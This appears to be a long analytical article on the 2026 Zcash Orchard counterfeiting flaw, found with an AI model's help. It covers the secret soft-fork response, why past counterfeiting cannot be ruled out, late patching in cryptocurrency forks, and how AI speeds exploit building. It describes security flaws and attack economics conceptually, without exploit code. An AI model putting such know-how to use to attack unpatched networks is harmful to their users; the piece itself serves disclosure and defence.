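In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a non-profit that funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, hired Taylor Hornby to look for flaws in it. Hornby had been a security engineer at the Electric Coin Company, Zcash's original developer. On 29 May Hornby found a flaw that would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins that nobody could tell from real ones. Zcash's engineers closed the affected part of the network about 70 hours after Hornby reported the flaw, and reopened it with a fix a day later.

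| Date | The Zcash flaw (times in UTC) |
|---|---|
| Found | Evening of 29 May 2026, North American time |
| Reported | 30 May, 05:53 |
| Fix written | A first version by 14:00 on 30 May |
| Fix visible | 2 June, after the engineers had blocked any attack |
| Fix released | 2 June |
| Fix installed | 3 June, 04:05 on the main network; later in many wallets |
| First attack | None known, but nobody can rule one out |

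### What a hidden payment has to prove

Zcash users can keep coins in a shielded pool, where the blockchain records payments without revealing the amounts or the people involved. The flaw was in Orchard, a shielded pool that opened on 31 May 2022. It held about 4.5 million coins, roughly 27% of the supply, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026). At the early June price of around $620, those coins were worth about $2.8 billion.

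The computers that check an Orchard payment can't read its contents, so the sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that shows the payment follows the rules and reveals nothing else. Those rules are expressed as a set of equations called a circuit. Orchard's circuit has to ensure that the coin exists, that the sender may spend it and that the amounts balance. It also has to prevent anyone from spending a coin twice. Each spent coin leaves a kind of serial number on the blockchain, which outsiders can't link to the coin, and the network rejects any payment that repeats a number. This prevents double spending only if each coin has exactly one valid number.

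Cryptographers call a circuit "sound" if nobody can produce an acceptable proof of something false. Orchard's circuit wasn't sound because its designers had left out a constraint. In one calculation, the circuit checked that several values matched one another but not that they matched the true value. A dishonest sender could therefore enter a false value, give one coin several valid serial numbers, and spend it several times.

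The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and describes a second danger. An attacker who could already read a user's incoming payments could also have stolen the coins. Some people keep their spending keys on a separate device so that a break-in on their computer can't empty their wallet, and the flaw would have defeated that protection.

### One day after the model's release

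Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used it for a narrowly targeted review of the Orchard circuit and found the flaw the next day (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*). With the model's help, Hornby wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it produced unlimited counterfeit coins, so there was little to dispute in triage. Hornby reported the flaw shortly before midnight to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which maintains the protocol, and they acknowledged the report about six and a half hours later.

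Hornby knew Zcash well, had built special software to direct the model, and chose the right part of the code, so someone else with a subscription might not have found the flaw as quickly. Wilcox and colleagues add that the AI tools were available only to "white-hat" researchers, who look for flaws to get them fixed. They don't explain whether this refers to the model itself or to special access with fewer safeguards. If only white-hat researchers could use the model, attackers had less of a chance to find the flaw than the dates suggest. If the ordinary version offered attackers the same help, they could have started searching on 28 May too.

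### Closing the pool without giving the reason

No single organisation could repair the flaw, because the circuit is part of the network's rules. Every node, a computer that checks payments and blocks, holds a key that determines which circuit a proof must satisfy. Correcting the circuit changes the key, and nodes with the old key reject the new proofs, so the repair needed a hard fork. But the code for the repair would have shown readers which constraint was missing, perhaps before most of the network had installed it.

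ZODL's engineers split the change into a soft fork and a hard fork. They first prepared the soft fork, which rejected every Orchard payment. Anyone who read its code could see that something was wrong with Orchard, but not what. The hard fork would then correct the circuit and reopen the pool. By then, an attacker who studied the repair could no longer use the flaw against Zcash.

A soft fork also requires fewer people to act in advance. Miners add new blocks to the chain, and once most of the mining power enforces the stricter rule, other nodes follow without an update. ZODL could therefore focus on a few large mining operators. Exchanges also needed to switch promptly to avoid crediting deposits from blocks that the network later discarded.

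ZODL's statement, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2026), and later accounts show how the information spread:

| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 29–30 May | ZODL's core engineers | The flaw |
| 30 May | Josh Swihart, head of ZODL | The flaw and a plan to repair it |
| From the evening of 31 May | Miners and exchanges | An upgrade was coming |
| Evening of 1 June | Miners and exchanges | The software that closed Orchard |
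| 2 June | The public | Orchard was closed because of a security problem |
| 3 June | The public | The circuit had been unsound |
| 4 June | The public | Nobody could rule out past counterfeiting |

Miners were reluctant to install urgent software without checking it. They and the exchanges wanted to read the code and compile it themselves, Swihart recalled in a post quoted in HODL FM's *Zcash fixes critical Orchard bug*. The two-step plan let them confirm, without seeing the flaw, that the code closed Orchard and did nothing harmful.

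The first attempt to activate the soft fork failed because the software had not been deployed widely enough. ZODL wrote a second patch with a later starting block. For a while, miners on the old and new rules built competing chains, and the network eventually discarded 25 blocks, about half an hour's worth. Swihart could not confirm until after 2 a.m. Eastern time that the new rules had won. The rush also shows in the release notes for zcashd, one of the two main node programs, where Zcash (2026) gives two different starting blocks, 60 apart. The earlier one was probably left over from the failed attempt.

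The soft fork is reported as taking effect on 1 June or 2 June, and both dates are correct, depending on the time zone. According to OSV, it took effect at about 21:30 Mountain time on 1 June, which was 03:30 UTC on 2 June. The block count is consistent with that time. The hard fork came 1,174 blocks later, at 04:05 UTC on 3 June. At Zcash's target of one block every 75 seconds, those blocks would take about 24.5 hours, which puts the soft fork at about 03:35 UTC on 2 June. Some reports give 02:00 UTC, which was the originally planned time.

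### What the closure gave away

Before the repair was ready, the developers told the public as little as they could. The zcashd notes call the closure "precautionary" and list it last among seven security items, after six about ways to crash or disrupt nodes. Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 4.5.3*, the notes for the other main node program, describes the soft fork only as a way to "mitigate a security issue". Bankless' *Zcash Pauses Orchard Pool for Emergency Fix as ZEC Surges Past $600* (2026) reported that an audit had found a problem with Orchard transactions and that there was no sign of an attack.

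The word "precautionary" understated the situation, because the upgrade was an emergency response to a working exploit. The notes described the upgrade as time-critical, included a request that operators keep staff on call, and announced a second release that would follow almost immediately. An experienced reader could tell from the notes that the last of the seven items was the important one, and that it concerned Orchard's rules rather than ordinary node software.

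A leak about the upgrade from a miner or exchange could have been dangerous. Someone who heard about it on the evening of 31 May had a little over a day to find the flaw and use it before the pool closed. Hornby had needed about a day to find it with the new model, and Chainguard's later search for the PHP flaw took hours, though it covered a far larger program. The failed activation added about an hour and a half to the time available. Once the pool closed, knowing about the upgrade no longer helped anyone attack Zcash itself, whereas public fixes to Firefox and Linux have no cut-off after which they stop being useful to attackers.

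For a day, owners could not move coins held in Orchard, although payments outside it continued. ZODL had hoped to reopen the pool at 14:00 Eastern time on 2 June, but miners asked for more time to test the hard fork, and it took effect ten hours later. The extra preparation helped, and Swihart described this step as smoother.

Ordinary users had more trouble. Some websites that display the blockchain were still running old nodes, so they showed no new blocks, and a rumour spread that Zcash had stopped (CryptoSlate's *Zcash was rumored to have stopped working*). On Zcash's forum, a Cake Wallet user who could not send coins asked whether the money was lost for good. It wasn't, but the wallet needed an update. ZODL lists wallet makers among those who helped with the response, but does not give the date it told them. Another forum member wrote that they would normally have had much more notice.

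The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports that some developers and commentators complained the network was so centralised that a small group of engineers, miners and exchanges could close Orchard in secret. They have a point, because a group that can freeze a quarter of the coins for a good reason could also do it for a bad one. But the miners used their own judgement. They read the code, compiled it and delayed the reopening, and the soft fork would have failed if most of them had refused.

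### Why nobody can rule out past counterfeiting

An attacker who used the flaw would have left nothing recognisable on the blockchain. A second serial number for the same coin looks like any other coin's, and the proof hides everything else. OSV notes that researchers could look for suspicious patterns, such as many payments that are later combined, but honest users produce similar patterns. If someone had stolen existing coins, the owner would eventually notice, though the theft might look as if the thief had obtained the owner's keys.

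Zcash does have a safeguard at the pool's boundary, which its developers call a turnstile. Payments into and out of a shielded pool are visible, so every node can keep a running balance:

```
balance = coins that have entered − coins that have left
```

The network rejects any payment that would take Orchard's balance below zero. If users have put 4 million coins into Orchard, no more than 4 million can come out, however many an attacker forges inside. Counterfeiting in Orchard therefore can't raise the total supply of Zcash above its planned maximum of 21 million.

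Wilcox and colleagues wrote that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins within Orchard, while the Zcash Foundation said that the flaw could not have inflated the total supply. The two statements are consistent because an attacker could have forged any number of coins inside the pool but taken out only as many as the pool's balance allowed.

The limit protects people outside Orchard by leaving any loss with the people inside it. If honest users held 4 million coins in Orchard and an attacker forged another 400,000 and withdrew them first, only 3.6 million could still be withdrawn, and the last honest users to withdraw would get nothing. ZODL wrote that users' funds "remained safe throughout", which is true only if nobody had used the flaw before Hornby found it.

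The turnstile is also poor evidence that nobody forged coins. It exposes counterfeiting only when withdrawals reach the limit. With more than 4 million coins in the pool, someone could have forged and withdrawn 100,000, worth $62 million at $620 each, without being detected. ZODL was right that there was no evidence of an attack, but even a large theft would probably have left none.

### What the new pool can show

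On 4 June, Shielded Labs proposed replacing Orchard with a new pool. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that the replacement, Ironwood, opened on 28 July and that Orchard became withdrawal-only. This makes the turnstile more useful, because new deposits can no longer hide an earlier theft and Orchard's balance can only fall.

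Shielded Labs first said that such an upgrade could prove there were no counterfeit coins in Orchard. MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* describes later posts by Zooko Wilcox, a founder of Zcash and Shielded Labs. Wilcox said the main purpose was to let any user verify the current supply, about 16 million coins, rather than to prove whether counterfeiting had ever happened. His description is better, because anyone can add up the balances of the pools. Ironwood holders also don't face the Orchard holders' risk of being too late to withdraw.

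A past theft would be discovered only if Orchard's balance ran out while people still had coins there. That could take years, and it might never happen. If honest users had lost the keys to 100,000 coins, an attacker could have withdrawn 100,000 forged ones without stopping anyone else from withdrawing theirs. Even if everyone else withdrew their coins successfully, an attacker could have forged coins and left them in the pool, although those coins would be worthless.

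One forum member worried that a quick thief would move the forged coins into Ironwood before honest owners moved theirs. The turnstile can't prevent that, because it counts coins but can't distinguish forged coins from real ones. Cautious owners therefore have a reason to leave early. Within hours of the opening, about 40,000 coins had moved to Ironwood and 3.6 million remained in Orchard, so there was no rush. But Orchard had previously held roughly 4.5 million, which suggests that some owners had left during June and July.

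Ironwood reuses the repaired Orchard circuit with small changes, but its developers have also formally verified it by proving mathematically that it meets a written specification. Sean Bowe, a Zcash co-founder, said this removed every source of undetectable counterfeiting from the new protocol. A correct proof would rule out a missing constraint like Orchard's, but the specification could still omit something that matters, so the turnstile remains worth having.

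### Two announcements and two market reactions

The flaw had little effect on Zcash's price until Shielded Labs explained that nobody could rule out past counterfeiting. On 2 June, while Orchard was closed and the reason was still secret, the price rose more than 14% to above $620. It was still near $620 after ZODL and the Foundation announced on 3 June that they had repaired a flaw in the circuit. Bitcoin had fallen more than 4% in the same session.

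The fall began after Shielded Labs' post on 4 June. Published figures range from 25%, which The Defiant reported for the previous 24 hours, to more than 50%. Much depends on the period chosen:

| Period | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First hours after the post on 4 June | Not given | −31% |
| Before the post to the low on 5 June | About $630 to $303 | −52% |
| Before the post to 8 June | About $630 to $429 | −32% |
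| Before the post to the opening of Ironwood, 28 July | About $630 to $475 | −25% |

The 31% comes from The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*, which says much of the fall came in the five hours after the post. The low and the partial recovery are from The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* (2026). The "over 30%" in OECD's *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Market Turmoil* (2026) could describe either the fall in the first hours or how far the price was still down after the rebound, but not the low between them.

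The timing makes the post the most likely cause, though other news may have contributed and Zcash had been volatile for months. Arthur Hayes, co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, sold all his Zcash. He thought counterfeiting was extremely unlikely but objected that nobody could formally prove it impossible.

ZODL correctly announced that there was no evidence of an attack, but left out the fact investors cared about most, that an attack would leave no evidence. People who bought at $620 on 3 June could have worked this out from the technical description, but few buyers can read a cryptographic circuit. The fall to $303 cut the paper value of the roughly 16 million coins in existence by about $5 billion. A project facing such a loss has a strong reason to publish only the reassuring facts. Shielded Labs published the rest the next day, when the repair was active and secrecy no longer protected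 anyone.

### Did the system work, or was Zcash lucky?

Swihart and ZODL presented the episode as proof that Zcash's preparations worked, and to a large extent the preparations did work. Shielded Labs had paid an expert to look for this kind of flaw, so Hornby was ready when a stronger model appeared. The engineers knew the circuit, had ways to reach miners, and could switch off one pool without stopping the whole network. PHP's developers would have no similar option in October, because websites could not stop using memory.

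Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) calls the speed of Hornby's find embarrassing. That criticism is strongest against the earlier reviews. Electric Coin Company's *New Release 4.5.1* describes how an internal review caught two other bugs in the Orchard circuit before its launch, one of which would have let people spend the same coin several times. The developers therefore knew what to look for, but they and outside auditors still missed this case for four years. After the repair, two consultants spent a week checking the Orchard code for similar mistakes (zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* (2026)). A week of expert time costs little compared with the $2.8 billion in the pool, and Zcash's organisations could have paid for many more such weeks before June.

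But Hornby had been searching since April and found the flaw only after Opus 4.8 came out. The older tools may not have been good enough, or Hornby may not have examined this part of the circuit as closely before. If Hornby needed the new model to find the flaw, another audit in 2025 might have missed it too.

Shielded Labs gives two main reasons to think nobody had used the flaw earlier. Many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it, and Hornby, who had unusual skill and new tools, probably found it before any attacker did. These reasons make an earlier attack less likely, but they don't rule out a patient attacker who found the flaw by hand, withdrew a modest sum and kept quiet.

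The rediscovery formula gives a rough idea of how the risk was spread over time. Attackers had about five days between the release of Opus 4.8 and the closing of Orchard. At the assumed pace for flaws that AI finds easily, 50% in 30 days, the chance that someone else found the flaw in that time is about 11%. Over the previous four years, at RAND's much slower rate of 5.7% a year, the chance is about 21%. If one finder in ten would attack, the chance of an attack is about 1% for the five days and 2% for the four years. Neither rate comes from cryptographic circuits, which few people can read, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, the estimates show how a fast response can leave most of the risk unaddressed, because most of it may come in the years before anyone reports the flaw.

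The response worked, but the claim that users escaped unharmed is only probable. A reader who replied to Wilcox and colleagues feared that next time a North Korean hacker with a newer model might find the flaw first. Projects like Zcash could reduce that risk if AI companies let them test their code with each new model before its release, as Anthropic did for its Project Glasswing partners. Shielded Labs says it has begun the next stage of its search with Anthropic's help.

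### Who else ran the Orchard code?

Closing Orchard on Zcash did not protect anyone else who used the same circuit. The flaw was in halo2_gadgets, a library of parts for building circuits, and affected every version before 0.5.0. Other projects could have used all of Orchard or put the flawed part in their own circuits.

ZODL says it shared information with the maintainers of other protocols that had deployed Orchard technology. It doesn't name them or say when it told them, and OSV's advisory doesn't include those details either. The public record therefore doesn't show which other networks were vulnerable, whether all of them were warned, or whether the warnings came before the repaired code was public. ZODL may have withheld the names to protect networks that had not finished their repairs. That would have been sensible in June, but there is less reason for it once the repairs are finished.

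Under the two-step plan, Zcash had blocked every attack before the code that revealed the flaw came out on 2 June. Any of these other projects that had not closed its own pool by then was exposed from that day, and ZODL's statement soon identified the faulty calculation in detail. Such a project might also have needed its own hard fork, and would then have had to persuade its miners or other operators to adopt it. A warning on 31 May, when Zcash's miners and exchanges got theirs, would have given it about two days.

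Projects that ZODL didn't contact had to notice the news themselves. The advisory, with instructions for downstream developers, appeared on 6 July, 33 days after the hard fork. The CVE record, OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), followed on 17 July. Developers who rely on automatic alerts from such databases could have gone more than a month without an alert, while anyone could read the fix. These alerts usually match the names and versions of the libraries a program lists, so a project that had copied the circuit into its own code under another name might not have received one even then.

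## Copies of Bitcoin and Zcash that were repaired late

Many cryptocurrencies began as copies of Bitcoin's or Zcash's code, and they often received fixes months after the original did. Three disclosures between 2018 and 2023, which predate AI searches for flaws, show how this happened. In each case, someone had to decide which copies to warn and when.

| | Bitcoin's inflation flaw | Zcash's first counterfeiting flaw | Halborn's findings |
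|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Reported 17 September 2018 | 1 March 2018 | March 2022 |
| First repair | Bitcoin Core, 17 September 2018 | Zcash, 28 October 2018 | Dogecoin, July 2022 |
| Warning to other projects | Two received the original report | Horizen and Komodo, 13 November 2018 | Litecoin, Zcash and others, 14 February 2023 |
| Publication | 20 September 2018 | 5 February 2019 | 13 March 2023, without technical details |
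| From first repair to publication | 3 days | 100 days | About eight months |

### Bitcoin announced half of its flaw

On 17 September 2018 an anonymous reporter warned that a faulty block could crash Bitcoin Core, the main program for running a Bitcoin node. Within three hours Matt Corallo, one of its developers, realised that the flaw also let a miner spend the same coins twice in one transaction and so create bitcoins from nothing. According to Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018), developers had removed a slow check for double spending to save time. A later check still caught the problem, but only by crashing the program. A redesign then weakened that check, so it no longer caught every such transaction.

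The developers published a fix seven hours after the report and described it only as a repair for the crash, although it also stopped the counterfeiting. They hoped that miners and businesses would upgrade before attackers learned that counterfeiting was possible. They also contacted Slush Pool, a large mining operation, which upgraded within 18 minutes of receiving the patch.

The full details of the flaw, CVE-2018-17144, stayed secret for three days, until someone described them on a public forum on 20 September. The author soon withdrew the post, but others had already repeated it. The developers then published everything. By then, they believed that more than half of Bitcoin's mining power had upgraded. According to Bitcoin Optech, nobody exploited the flaw on the main network, although someone did on the test network.

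Announcing that the flaw could crash the software, but not that it let anyone create coins, worked well for Bitcoin. It was less helpful to other coins with the same code, because a maintainer with little time will hurry more to stop counterfeiting than to prevent a crash. Bitcoin ABC, whose developer had received the original report, published its own fix one minute after Bitcoin Core. Projects that had not been told privately had to notice the public announcement.

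Pigeoncoin, a tiny copy of Bitcoin, did not repair the flaw in time. On 26 September, nine days after Bitcoin's fix and six after the full disclosure, an attacker created 235 million pigeoncoins, worth about $15,000 (CoinDesk's *'Bitcoin Bug' Exploited on Crypto Fork as Attacker Prints 235 Million Pigeoncoins* (2018)). This equaled about a quarter of the existing supply. One of the few exchanges that listed the coin suspended trading, and Pigeoncoin's developers then released a fix borrowed from Bitcoin's. The Next Web's *Hackers exploit Bitcoin inflation bug to print 235M fake Pigeoncoins* (2018) calls the attack the first successful use of the flaw in the wild.

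Scott Roberts, another cryptocurrency developer, knew of no other victims and thought most coins had updated, so one theft doesn't show that copies in general were vulnerable. But the flaw was probably easier to exploit on a small coin, because the attacker had to mine a block, which takes expensive equipment on Bitcoin but much less equipment on a network with few miners.

### Zcash warned two copies and left out a third

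Zcash's first counterfeiting flaw came from a mistake in an academic paper. The paper described how to generate the public values that Zcash's zero-knowledge proofs depend on, but its procedure also produced extra values that nobody needed. Anyone who had them could forge a proof. Zcash's software didn't contain the extra values, but a transcript of the procedure on the Zcash company's website did. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, noticed the problem on 1 March 2018.

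Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* describes how the company then took down the transcript and pretended to have deleted it by accident. Gabizon suggested an emergency hard fork, but a colleague, Sean Bowe, proposed hiding the repair in Sapling, a planned upgrade that would introduce a new proof system. The company chose Bowe's plan, and only four people knew about the flaw until Sapling took effect on 28 October. Zcash therefore stayed vulnerable for almost eight months, compared with about three days after Taylor Hornby reported the Orchard flaw in 2026.

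On 13 November the company emailed Horizen and Komodo, two projects that had copied Zcash's code and together accounted for more than two-thirds of the market value it wanted to protect. The company explained the danger and recommended the new proof system, but left out the cause of the flaw. It set a limit of 90 days before publication. Because the new system also performed better, both projects could adopt it without hinting that anything was wrong. Horizen finished its upgrade by 18 January 2019. It had asked to see the full details before publication, but the Zcash company had not agreed.

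Despite this caution, Bowe put a reconstructed transcript back online on 18 November, five days after the emails. Zcash no longer depended on its secrecy, but Horizen did not finish its repair for another two months. The danger was probably small, because an attacker would still have had to work out which values mattered.

Bitcoin Private, a third copy, got no warning and was apparently still vulnerable when the company disclosed the flaw on 5 February, according to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019). Bowe said there was "no way for us to responsibly disclose" the flaw to its team. Analysts had found signs that someone involved in Bitcoin Private had secretly created coins for themselves at its launch. The team accepted the substance of this but said it did not know who was responsible.

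That was a good reason for distrust, because someone who knows of a cryptocurrency flaw can often exploit it easily and anonymously, as Neha Narula of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Hackett. But the Zcash company was also judging a rival. Bitcoin Private descended from ZClassic, whose founders had copied Zcash to remove a payment that helped fund the company. Size does not explain the choice very well either. At publication, Bitcoin Private's coins were worth $18 million and Horizen's $22 million, although Komodo's were worth $72 million. Whatever its team had done, Bitcoin Private's ordinary users learned of the danger at the same time as any attacker.

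### Halborn and the 280 networks

In March 2022 Dogecoin hired the security company Halborn to examine its code. Halborn found several serious flaws, which Dogecoin's developers had repaired by July. The worst let an attacker shut down nodes with specially made messages, which could make the network easier to take over. Halborn later found that at least some of these flaws, or variants of them, affected more than 280 other networks, with over $25 billion at risk.

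Schwartz (2023), in *Massive vulnerabilities revealed at Dogecoin, Litecoin, and Zcash*, reports that Halborn did not contact the other projects until 14 February 2023, about seven months after Dogecoin's repair. During that time anyone could compare Dogecoin's repaired code with the code of related projects. Halborn needed some of those months to find out how far the flaws had spread, but neither its announcement nor Schwartz's account explains why that took until February.

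Halborn published 27 days after the private warnings. By then, Litecoin's developers had a fixed version (ForkLog), and Zcash had held back its own release to give other projects time to finish theirs. Halborn withheld the technical details and its exploit kit, but its co-founder, Steve Walbroehl, warned that some projects had not yet applied the fixes and that node owners still had to install them.

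Halborn described its attempt to reach the affected networks as a "good faith effort" and invited any it had missed to get in touch. It did not list the 280 networks or say how many had replied. The count is also hard for outsiders to judge, because Halborn said only that at least one of the flaws "may be" exploitable on each network. Several of the flaws it found in Dogecoin were old Bitcoin flaws that were already public and had CVE numbers, so Dogecoin could have repaired them without hiring anyone.

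### Measuring what the copies missed

In *BlockScope*, Yi, Fang and colleagues (2022) took 32 security fixes from Bitcoin and six from Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, and looked for them in 16 well-known copies of the two. They found 110 cases in which a copy still had one of the flaws, 101 with an automated tool and nine by hand. Dogecoin lacked 16 of the 32 Bitcoin fixes and Ravencoin 15, while Bitcoin Cash lacked one and Qtum none.

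The researchers counted 119 fixes in place and 104 missing across the Bitcoin copies. Ethereum's copies had 19 in place and six missing. These projects were among the largest in cryptocurrency, so the many small copies may be in a worse state. However, the researchers chose fixes that would apply to most copies, and a random selection would probably have found fewer missing.

A copy can also pick up a flaw after it splits from the original. In 41 of the 110 cases, the flaw was in the code from the start. In another 25, the copy's developers added it later by taking a faulty change from the original and missing the correction. The other 44 came from a combination of several changes. Taking selected updates from the original can therefore make a copy less safe if its developers don't watch for later fixes to them.

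The researchers reported every flaw they found. By late July 2022, developers had fixed 30 and accepted another ten for repair. They had acknowledged 34 without promising a fix, rejected four, and not answered about the remaining 32. DigiByte's developers ignored all 11 of the reports they received. Developers were more willing to act on flaws with a CVE number, but only four of the 32 Bitcoin fixes had one. When a copy has few developers, they can easily miss a fix without a CVE number, though Linus Torvalds may be right that such labels encourage people to ignore unlabelled fixes.

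*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) measured how long 47 Bitcoin changes, most of them security fixes, took to reach five copies of Bitcoin. These delays are hard to measure because developers of a copy often move their own changes on top of a newer version of Bitcoin. This step, called rebasing, overwrites the dates in the copy's history. The researchers recovered the dates from a public archive of activity on GitHub, where the projects keep their code.

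The two studies found typical delays of several months to a few years, but they disagree about individual coins. Andreina and colleagues put most of Dash's delays at 200 to 400 days, while Yi and colleagues found that 80% of its fixes took more than 800 days. Much of this difference probably comes from how each team dated a fix. Andreina and colleagues used the earliest sign of a fix in the copy's code, while Yi and colleagues counted a fix only once it appeared in a release that users could install. For example, one change to Bitcoin's rules reached Dogecoin's code within about 150 to 250 days but did not appear in a release until day 958.

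The release date matters more to users, and even the average delays up to release are too low. Yi and colleagues could measure a delay only when the fix had arrived, so their averages leave out the 110 flaws that the copies still had.

### Why renamed code escapes a text search

Searching every copy for the faulty lines from the original can reveal a missing fix, but an exact search can fail if a copy's developers have edited the code. For example, the original might contain the line `if (amount > limit)`, while a copy with renamed variables contains `if (value > maximum)`. Both lines do the same thing, but the search finds no match. Adding or moving a line nearby can also break the match if the search compares several lines at once.

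Yi and colleagues' tool, BlockScope, first looks for the code around the place where a fix belongs. It then scores how closely the copy's code resembles the original's, allowing for changed and reordered lines. They compared it with ReDeBug, an older tool that requires lines to match exactly:

| How the copy differs from the original | Missing fixes | Found by ReDeBug | Found by BlockScope |
|---|---|---|---|
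| Only in spacing, layout or comments | 49 | 42 | 49 |
| Also in names, values or types | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Also in added, removed or changed lines | 56 | 15 | 48 |
| All | 110 | 57 | 101 |

More than half of the missing fixes were in code where someone had changed more than the names. Developers who relied on a search for exact matches would have missed about half of their project's problems and could easily have concluded that it was safe.

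Matching code by similarity also sometimes produces false alarms. Bitcoin fixed one flaw by deleting a function, and BlockScope flagged four copies that still had the function. All four were safe because they had never taken the other half of the faulty code. BlockScope also doesn't try to recognise code that someone has completely rewritten but that behaves the same way, since that requires understanding what the code does. Language models should be better at that, though these results don't cover them.

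### Deciding whom to warn

Andreina and colleagues want people who find a flaw to tell the developers of every copy before publishing it. Their strongest case is a Bitcoin flaw from 2017 that could have let an attacker run commands on some users' computers. Bitcoin's developers fixed it in days but kept quiet about it for 21 months. Dogecoin, DigiByte, Monacoin and Litecoin adopted the fix within 91 to 151 days, long before the flaw was published. Dash adopted it five months after publication. A private warning would probably have helped Dash. The long silence clearly helped the other four, but only because no attacker recognised that the public fix closed a security hole.

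Telling every network about a flaw makes a leak much more likely. At the 1% chance per member used in the PHP example, the chance of a leak from at least one of Halborn's 280 networks would be about 94%. Withholding the warning is no safer for the copies, because attackers can then learn from the original's public fix what to look for in all of them.

A rough rule helps to weigh one more warning. Let V be the money at risk in the copy, a the chance that it repairs the flaw in time if someone warns it, and p the chance of an attack if it stays vulnerable. Let q be the chance that the warning leaks and leads to attacks elsewhere, and W the money still at risk in other projects. The warning does more good than harm if

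```
a × p × V > q × W
```

Take Bitcoin Private in November 2018, using the market values from the following February. V is $18 million, and W is the $94 million in Komodo and Horizen. If a is 50% and p is 20%, a warning would have saved $1.8 million on average, so it was worth sending only if the chance of a damaging leak was below about 1.9%. Given its team's reputation, the Zcash company could reasonably have thought the chance was higher. (Market value overstates what a thief could take, since selling that many coins would crash the price, but it does so on both sides.)

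But once the large projects were safe, the same warning would have been worth sending unless the chance of a leak was above 18%, assuming the remaining copies held $10 million. Zooko Wilcox, the company's head, told Hackett that the company hadn't wanted to tell more people until most of the money was protected. By that reasoning, it could have warned Bitcoin Private as soon as both Horizen and Komodo had upgraded. Horizen was ready 18 days before publication. Even a few days' notice would have let Bitcoin Private switch off its private payments, a step the company recommended for anyone who could not upgrade at once.

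Choosing which projects to warn by market value protects the most money with the fewest emails, but it always leaves out small coins like Pigeoncoin. Requiring a working security contact is fairer, since a small project can easily set one up. Horizen already had an agreement with the Zcash company to exchange reports of flaws, and Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, had published a shared list of contacts at cryptocurrency projects. Having a contact also helps estimate a, the chance that a warning leads to a repair. Warning a project that ignores its reports, as DigiByte did, adds risk without protecting anyone.

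Whether a copy's developers can be trusted to keep a flaw secret is the hardest test to apply fairly, especially when the finder competes with them. An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC could decide with less at stake, but one more party would then know about the flaw.

The Zcash company also tried to lower the risk by sending a remedy without an explanation. This would probably work less well today. The company's email named the affected proof system and said that the flaw allowed unlimited counterfeiting, and Chainguard's AI model found the PHP flaw in 2026 from a much vaguer hint. The Zcash flaw, which Gabizon found, was unusually subtle, so a model might still have missed it.

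### Bitcoin Core's separate route for easy flaws

Bitcoin Core changed its disclosure policy on 22 October 2026, according to the news site AiSeek's *Bitcoin Core Alters Bug Disclosure Policy as AI Audits Surface 4,962 Findings* (2026). During triage, its developers may now label a flaw "easily discoverable", for instance if someone could find it with a simple request to a language model. They will then quickly publish a release and an advisory instead of keeping a long embargo. Since 2024, the project has disclosed other flaws of medium or high severity only after the last affected version is out of support, often more than a year after the first fix.

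This split fits the rediscovery figures, but it has mixed effects on copies. An advisory gives their developers a clear signal, which most of Bitcoin's past fixes lacked. But a copy that takes 91 to 151 days to adopt a fix, as four coins did with the 2017 flaw, will still be vulnerable when the advisory comes out. If the flaw is easy to find, waiting wouldn't have protected the copy for long. But if the original project's developers also label harder-to-find flaws as easy, slower copies will be exposed to attacks that a longer wait might have prevented.

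### What AI changes for attackers and for copies

Attackers did not need AI to find copies that lacked a fix. In 2022 BlockScope checked all 38 fixes against their 16 possible targets in about two minutes, in a virtual machine on a laptop. Exploiting the flaws was often simple too. Yi and colleagues followed a public write-up of one Bitcoin flaw to exploit it in five copies, and they exploited another flaw in six by making small changes to a public script.

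AI helps attackers most when nobody has published an exploit, or when a copy's code has changed too much for a text search to find the flaw. The tests on Firefox and Windows showed that models can build attacks from fixes alone. It is fairly safe to infer that they could do the same across dozens of copied coins, since an attack on the original often needs only small changes to work on a copy. Small coins would then lose some of the protection that their low value gives them. Stealing $15,000 in pigeoncoins is hardly worth several weeks of an expert's time, but it becomes more worthwhile if a model can do most of the work for $1,000, roughly what each later Firefox attack cost Epoch AI.

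Defenders can search on the same scale. In August 2026 a volunteer group called Bitcoin Red Team used AI agents to examine 390 Bitcoin-related projects in about 30 hours (InternetUA's *ШІ знайшов майже 5000 вразливостей у проєктах Bitcoin* (2026)). It recorded 4,962 possible flaws and rated 85 critical. The volunteers had reproduced only about a fifth of the findings by running code, so many of the others may be wrong. When they published these figures, they had reported findings to only 19 projects. The search covered all kinds of flaws, not only missing fixes, but it suggests that AI has sped up finding flaws more than it has sped up warning the affected projects.

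Models can also help to write the repair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, tested tools that carry a security fix from one version or project to another. The best was PortGPT, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now a very old model. It succeeded in 62.7% of the 118 cases that crossed from one project to another, such as a code fork. Its results across all 634 cases depended heavily on how far the code had changed:

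| What the fix needs | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 85.2% |
| A different place in the code | 74.4% |
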